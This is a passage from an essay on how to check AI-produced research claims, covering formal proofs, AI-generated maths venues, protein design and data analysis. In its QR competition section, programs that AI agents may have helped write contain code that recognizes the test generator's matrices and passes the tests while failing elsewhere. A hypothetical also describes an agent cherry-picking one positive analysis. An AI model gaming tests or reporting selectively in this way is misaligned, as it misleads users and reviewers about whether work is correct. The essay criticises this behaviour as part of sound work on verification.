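A budget line avoids these problems because nobody has to prove compliance. Garg's rate was roughly $900 a paper at list prices, so a project that produced ten papers would need about $9,000 for computing, and more for people's time. The line could also pay for AI systems that search for proofs directly in Lean, so that any result is formalized from the start. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that one agent solved nine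 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, each success cost about $12,000. Newer models may well do better, but a funder should expect to pay for many failures.

The NIH had a working archive before it made deposit compulsory. A library with reviewed definitions would play a similar role for mathematicians, which is another reason for funders to pay for libraries before they impose conditions.

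### Separate venues for AI results

Mathematicians could keep AI-generated papers out of journals and discuss them elsewhere, instead of requiring formalization. Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, started ProofForum for this purpose. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public collection where people can find gaps in AI-generated proofs, repair them, point out earlier work and eventually certify the results. The site could credit the people who generate, verify and explain a proof separately. It could also save computing by showing researchers what others had already tried.

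Hexagon, a newer repository, accepts research-level work without peer review and labels each text by how much of it people wrote and how much of it they understand. MathHelm (2026) is a forum where researchers comment under their real names on AI-generated papers, including those in OpenAI's October release.

The main argument against relying on these venues is that few people may read the papers posted there. Craven points out that mathematicians referee papers partly because they want others to referee theirs, and an AI system cannot return the favour. His point is about journals, but it applies equally to forums. MathHelm's founders accept that mathematicians have "no obligation" to check AI-generated papers and hope that people who happen to read part of one will share what they notice. This could work for an exciting result, but most of the papers would probably get no comments.

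A venue that accepts unchecked proofs also leaves the checking to its readers. Trombetti has posted papers claiming to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection in group theory, without checking every detail himself. He says this is partly the point of the experiment and that nobody has to read the papers. But a specialist who reads one could spend days on a proof that a formalization attempt might have shown to be incomplete. Trombetti responds to calls for Lean by saying that a formal proof does not show a student which hypothesis matters or how the argument might generalize. That is a good reason to want an explanation as well, but it doesn't justify asking people to explain a proof that may be wrong.

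Sorting papers by origin would also bring back the problem of defining AI use. Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos would not know where to send their theorem, and authors who wanted a journal publication for their careers would have a reason to hide the model's help. Goldman suggests a better division, with arXiv for "digested" papers and Hexagon for raw material. An AI-generated proof could then move to arXiv once somebody understood it and wrote it up properly.

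## Standards for AI-produced claims outside mathematics

In most sciences, a proof assistant can't determine whether a paper's main claim is true, because the claim depends on measurements as well as logic. AI systems also make these claims easier to produce, so editors in other fields face much the same problem as mathematics editors. The evidence they can ask for depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What settles it | What can still be wrong |
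| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | A theorem follows from certain axioms | A proof checker | The formal statement may not match the paper |
| Computation | A program gives a certain output for certain inputs | Running the code again | The program may fail on other inputs |
| Claim about the world | A protein binds to a certain target | An experiment, and preferably a replication | The result may not hold under other conditions |
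| Data analysis | In a set of patient records, people who took a drug lived longer | Open data and code, and a plan that the authors fixed in advance | The records may be inaccurate or unrepresentative |

Many papers make more than one kind of claim, and a check on one does nothing for the others.

### Software that passes its tests

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of graphics-processor programmers, held a competition to write the fastest program for QR factorization. QR factorization rewrites a matrix as the product of two simpler ones, and many programs use it to solve systems of equations. Entrants could use AI coding agents, and one reported making more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. Each program had to pass 22 accuracy tests and then 12 more that also measured its speed. The winner was 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls a routine written by the chip maker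 NVIDIA.

Fountoulakis and colleagues then tested the five highest-ranked programs on 1,050 cases. They produced the inputs with the organizers' generator and used the same checker and accuracy requirements.

| Program | Failures in 1,050 cases |
| --- | --- |
| First place | 155 (15%) |
| Second place | 46 (4%) |
| Third place | 327 (31%) |
| Fourth place | 3 (0.3%) |
| Fifth place | 357 (34%) |
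| Baseline | 0 |

Re-running the 12 timed cases would have confirmed the competition's results, because the programs did pass those tests. But users also need the programs to work on other matrices. Four of the five programs contained special code for matrices built the way the generator builds them. When one of the four recognized a certain type of matrix with 1,024 columns, it processed only 768 of those columns.

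It is unclear how much of this code AI systems wrote, and people also write programs to fit a test. But an agent that can try 1,500 versions against fixed tests has many more chances than a person to find one that passes but is unreliable. Testing on inputs the entrants have never seen is a much better check and requires few resources.

Even fresh inputs can't cover every case, so Fountoulakis and colleagues propose VERNA, a system that would use proved error bounds to choose what to test. An error bound limits how inaccurate a method can be on every input that meets certain conditions. The team is collecting these bounds in a Lean library, but still has work to do on exceptional values such as infinities. This gap matters because the winning program returned non-finite values on some inputs.

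### Proofs about software

A claim that a program works on every possible input is deductive, so a proof checker can settle it if someone describes the program and the computer formally. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes doing this with the company Theorem for 123 open-source libraries.

Fuzz testing feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had fuzz tests for these libraries, and Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash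 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

People had written the fuzz tests before anyone asked Claude for a proof. They therefore served some of the purpose of a challenge file, since Claude could not choose an easier property to prove. The resulting guarantee is still much narrower than "these libraries are secure":

- It covers 239 entry points, the small programs through which the tests call the libraries, and other uses of the libraries may behave differently.
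- It says that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
- It assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a formal model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, which few laptops or phones use.
- Claude patched some bugs along the way, so in those cases the proof covers the repaired code. Someone running the old version gets no guarantee.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. A payroll program that adds tax instead of subtracting it could still be proved never to crash. Programmers call this a logic bug, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

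Proving something closer to what users want means writing a longer specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves. Reading those lines carefully would still take 260 hours at the 100 lines an hour assumed earlier for mathematical definitions.

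Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw the same conclusion from their work at a company that sells formal verification. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. Their company would benefit if customers believed this, but the Signal figures support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but gains little confidence from hearing that somebody has "formally verified" a system, because people mean such different things by it. An editor who receives that claim should ask for the property and the assumptions, just as a mathematics editor should ask for the formal statement.

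### Protein designs that had to work in a laboratory

Computation alone cannot settle whether a new protein sticks to its target. Scientists design small proteins called binders to attach to a particular protein in the body, for example to block a signal that causes inflammation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests of binders based on designs by GPT-6.2.

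GPT-6 designed three-dimensional shapes to fit five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 candidates and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of those 35, 18 were for a single target, and another target had only one.

All 322 candidates had scored well enough on a computer to be worth making. If OpenAI had announced them all as new binders on that evidence, laboratory tests would have failed to confirm about nine in ten. A journal should therefore treat an untested design as a prediction, however good its computer scores are.

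The experiment also shows that the check has to match the claim, just as a formal statement has to match the theorem. The 10.9% measures what GPT-6.2 and the specialized models achieved together, so it is weaker evidence for "intrinsic" ability than the title suggests. Binding is also just an early step towards a medicine. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later.

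Success rates also depend heavily on the task. When the models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. 凤凰网 compares the 10.9% for new binders with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. That comparison is rough because results from separate experiments can differ for reasons other than the model used.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), a study from Anthropic, had a stronger experimental design. Claude models were given 16 targets and ran the whole design process using specialized open-source tools. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had produced a sequence or how highly the model had ranked it, and neither saw the other's data. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets.

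For one target, a binder had already won an open competition. Shanehsazzadeh had that protein remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's designs. Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly. This is a much fairer test than comparing 10.9% with a figure from an older paper.

Anthropic still chose the targets, paid the laboratories and interpreted the data, so this was not a fully independent replication. But the company reported the failures, including a target for which no design worked, and released the designs, the prompts and the binding data. Another group could repeat the work, though the computing budget for a single target was $10,000, before any laboratory costs.

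### Choices in the analysis

Deciding which proteins counted as binders required data analysis after the laboratory tests, and the two laboratories used different criteria. Shanehsazzadeh therefore relabelled one laboratory's raw measurements. One of the 16 targets clumped together during the tests and gave no usable measurements, so he left out its 120 designs. Other reasonable choices give different hit rates.

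| Rule | Designs that bound |
| --- | --- |
| One laboratory's own labels, for the designs on which it returned a result | 336 of 1,296 (26%) |
| Both laboratories' data, without the failed target | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |
| The same, counting every design for the failed target as a failure | 354 of 1,440 (25%) |
| Only the design that Claude ranked first for each target in each campaign | 49% |

The first three figures are so close that the exclusion hardly matters. The last one measures how well Claude can pick its best design, so it would be misleading as an overall success rate. Readers can recalculate the 27% because the data for those 1,320 designs are public.

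Choices like these do more damage when authors make them after seeing the results. Suppose a drug has no effect, and an AI agent analyses a trial in 20 ways, using different age groups, outcomes and cut-offs. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower. The authors could publish only an analysis that showed an effect, with genuine data and working code, and anyone who re-ran it would get the same result.

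Re-running the code is therefore a weak check on a data analysis, even if an AI agent does it for every paper. It catches coding mistakes and mismatched numbers, but it doesn't reveal the 19 analyses the authors left out. A plan fixed in advance deals with this problem, because readers can see which analysis the authors committed to. AI systems could also help by running all 20 analyses and reporting every result, which used to be too much work for most authors.

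### Checking is becoming the bottleneck

Nearly half of the 637 scientists in the United States and Britain surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average the scientists said it saved them almost seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. *AI in Science* combined the survey with records of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models.

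These backlog figures are scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog may only mean that they now have more ideas. Either way, a larger share of ideas is waiting to be tested. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory, where scientists have to settle claims about the world. Gamble describes the result as a gap between what scientists can design or predict and what they can validate.

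Individual scientists check some of what AI systems give them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked answers to the other two-thirds without telling ChatGPT, for example by reading them or testing code.

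AI systems could relieve the bottleneck if they were good judges of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model barely beat chance. A November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026), found two newer models near chance and one below it.

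TASTE covers one field and tests which idea is better, not whether a result is correct. Tests on refereeing have shown that the same models can be much better at finding specific errors. So a journal could use AI to look for mistakes in a paper, but should not let it decide which experiments deserve funding or which papers matter.

Journals' current rules do little to get results checked. Elsevier's and Springer Nature's disclosure policies apply well beyond mathematics, many ICLR authors attach statements about AI use to their submissions, and arXiv's one-year ban also covers other sciences. Disclosure informs readers and the ban punishes obvious carelessness, but neither requires anyone to repeat an experiment. Data-sharing rules do more to make checking possible, although authors often fail to share data they promised.

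Journals could ask for more, since refereeing is fairly new at many of them. Fukui notes that *Nature* only began requiring referee reports for every paper in 1973.

### A general standard

The cases above suggest four conditions for a good check on an AI-produced claim.

1. **It is independent of the system that made the claim.** Rocq's kernel does not care how Claude found a proof, whereas the QR programs could recognize the tests they had to pass.
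2. **It is cheap to repeat.** If only one group can afford the check, readers have to take that group's word for it.
3. **It matches what the authors claim.** A no-crash proof does not show that software is secure, and binding does not show that a protein is a medicine.
4. **An accountable person stands behind it.** Somebody has to answer for choices that no program can settle, such as the specification or the decision to exclude a target.

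| Case | Independent? | Cheap to repeat? | Matched to the claim? | Accountable person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs for 123 libraries | Yes, Rocq's kernel | Automatic for the published proofs, but there is a lot to check | Yes for crashes, no for security in general | Named researchers |
| QR competition | Only partly, since programs could fit the tests | Yes | No | Entrants, some known only by usernames |
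| OpenAI's protein designs | Partly, since a partner company did the tests | No | Partly, since specialized models helped | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's protein designs | Mostly, with two laboratories that did not know the rankings | No | Yes for binding | A named scientist |

None of the four cases fully meets the standard, but applying it reveals a specific weakness in each. The QR competition needed new inputs, and OpenAI's claim needed narrower wording or an experiment without the specialized models. The second condition is the hardest to meet in experimental science, where an easy test is often impossible. In those fields, a journal could ask for enough detail and material for another laboratory to repeat the work, and require replication only when a mistake would have serious consequences, for instance before doctors rely on the result.

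The fourth condition, an accountable person, is easy to meet formally. Anthropic's protein study lists "Claude Science" as an author ahead of Shanehsazzadeh, and a journal that follows COPE would not accept an AI system as an author. But the study does name a person, Shanehsazzadeh, as the contact for questions. The other conditions are still necessary because an honest scientist can vouch for a false result.

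A journal could apply the standard by asking authors to list each main claim, what kind of claim it is, what check it has passed and who ran the check. For OpenAI's proteins, the list would separate 35 designs with detected binding from everything that rests on computer scores. The list would take an author perhaps an hour to write, and the journal would not have to define AI assistance, because the same list makes sense for any paper.

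### Where the standard fails

It works badly for theories. A physicist can use a kernel to check that a prediction follows from certain equations, but whether the equations describe nature has to be tested by observation, and that test may be decades away. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. An AI system could produce hundreds of theories that fit all the existing data, and none of the four conditions would help an editor choose between them. Editors would have to judge which ones are worth testing, and the TASTE results are a reason not to leave that judgement to a model.

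Qualitative research has a different problem because nobody can re-run studies such as Greiffenhagen's interviews with journal editors. Another interviewer would get different answers, and two careful readers could draw different conclusions from the same transcript. A journal can check that an AI system has not invented a quotation, if somebody keeps the recordings, and can ask a second researcher to read a sample. Neither check can show that an interpretation is right, and interviewees who were promised confidentiality may not want strangers to read what they said.

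Even an ordinary data analysis can't meet the standard if its data are proprietary. In the two large studies of how scientists use AI, Google researchers helped to analyse Gemini conversations, and people working for OpenAI analysed ChatGPT messages. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products help science, and outsiders can't freely inspect the conversations, which users expect to stay private. Readers therefore can't confirm the findings from the raw records, though the findings may well be right, and the scientists' growing backlog hardly flatters AI companies. A company could let an outside researcher run an agreed analysis on its computers and publish the result whatever it shows. Readers would then have to trust the researcher instead of the company, which is better but still far from a check that anyone can repeat.
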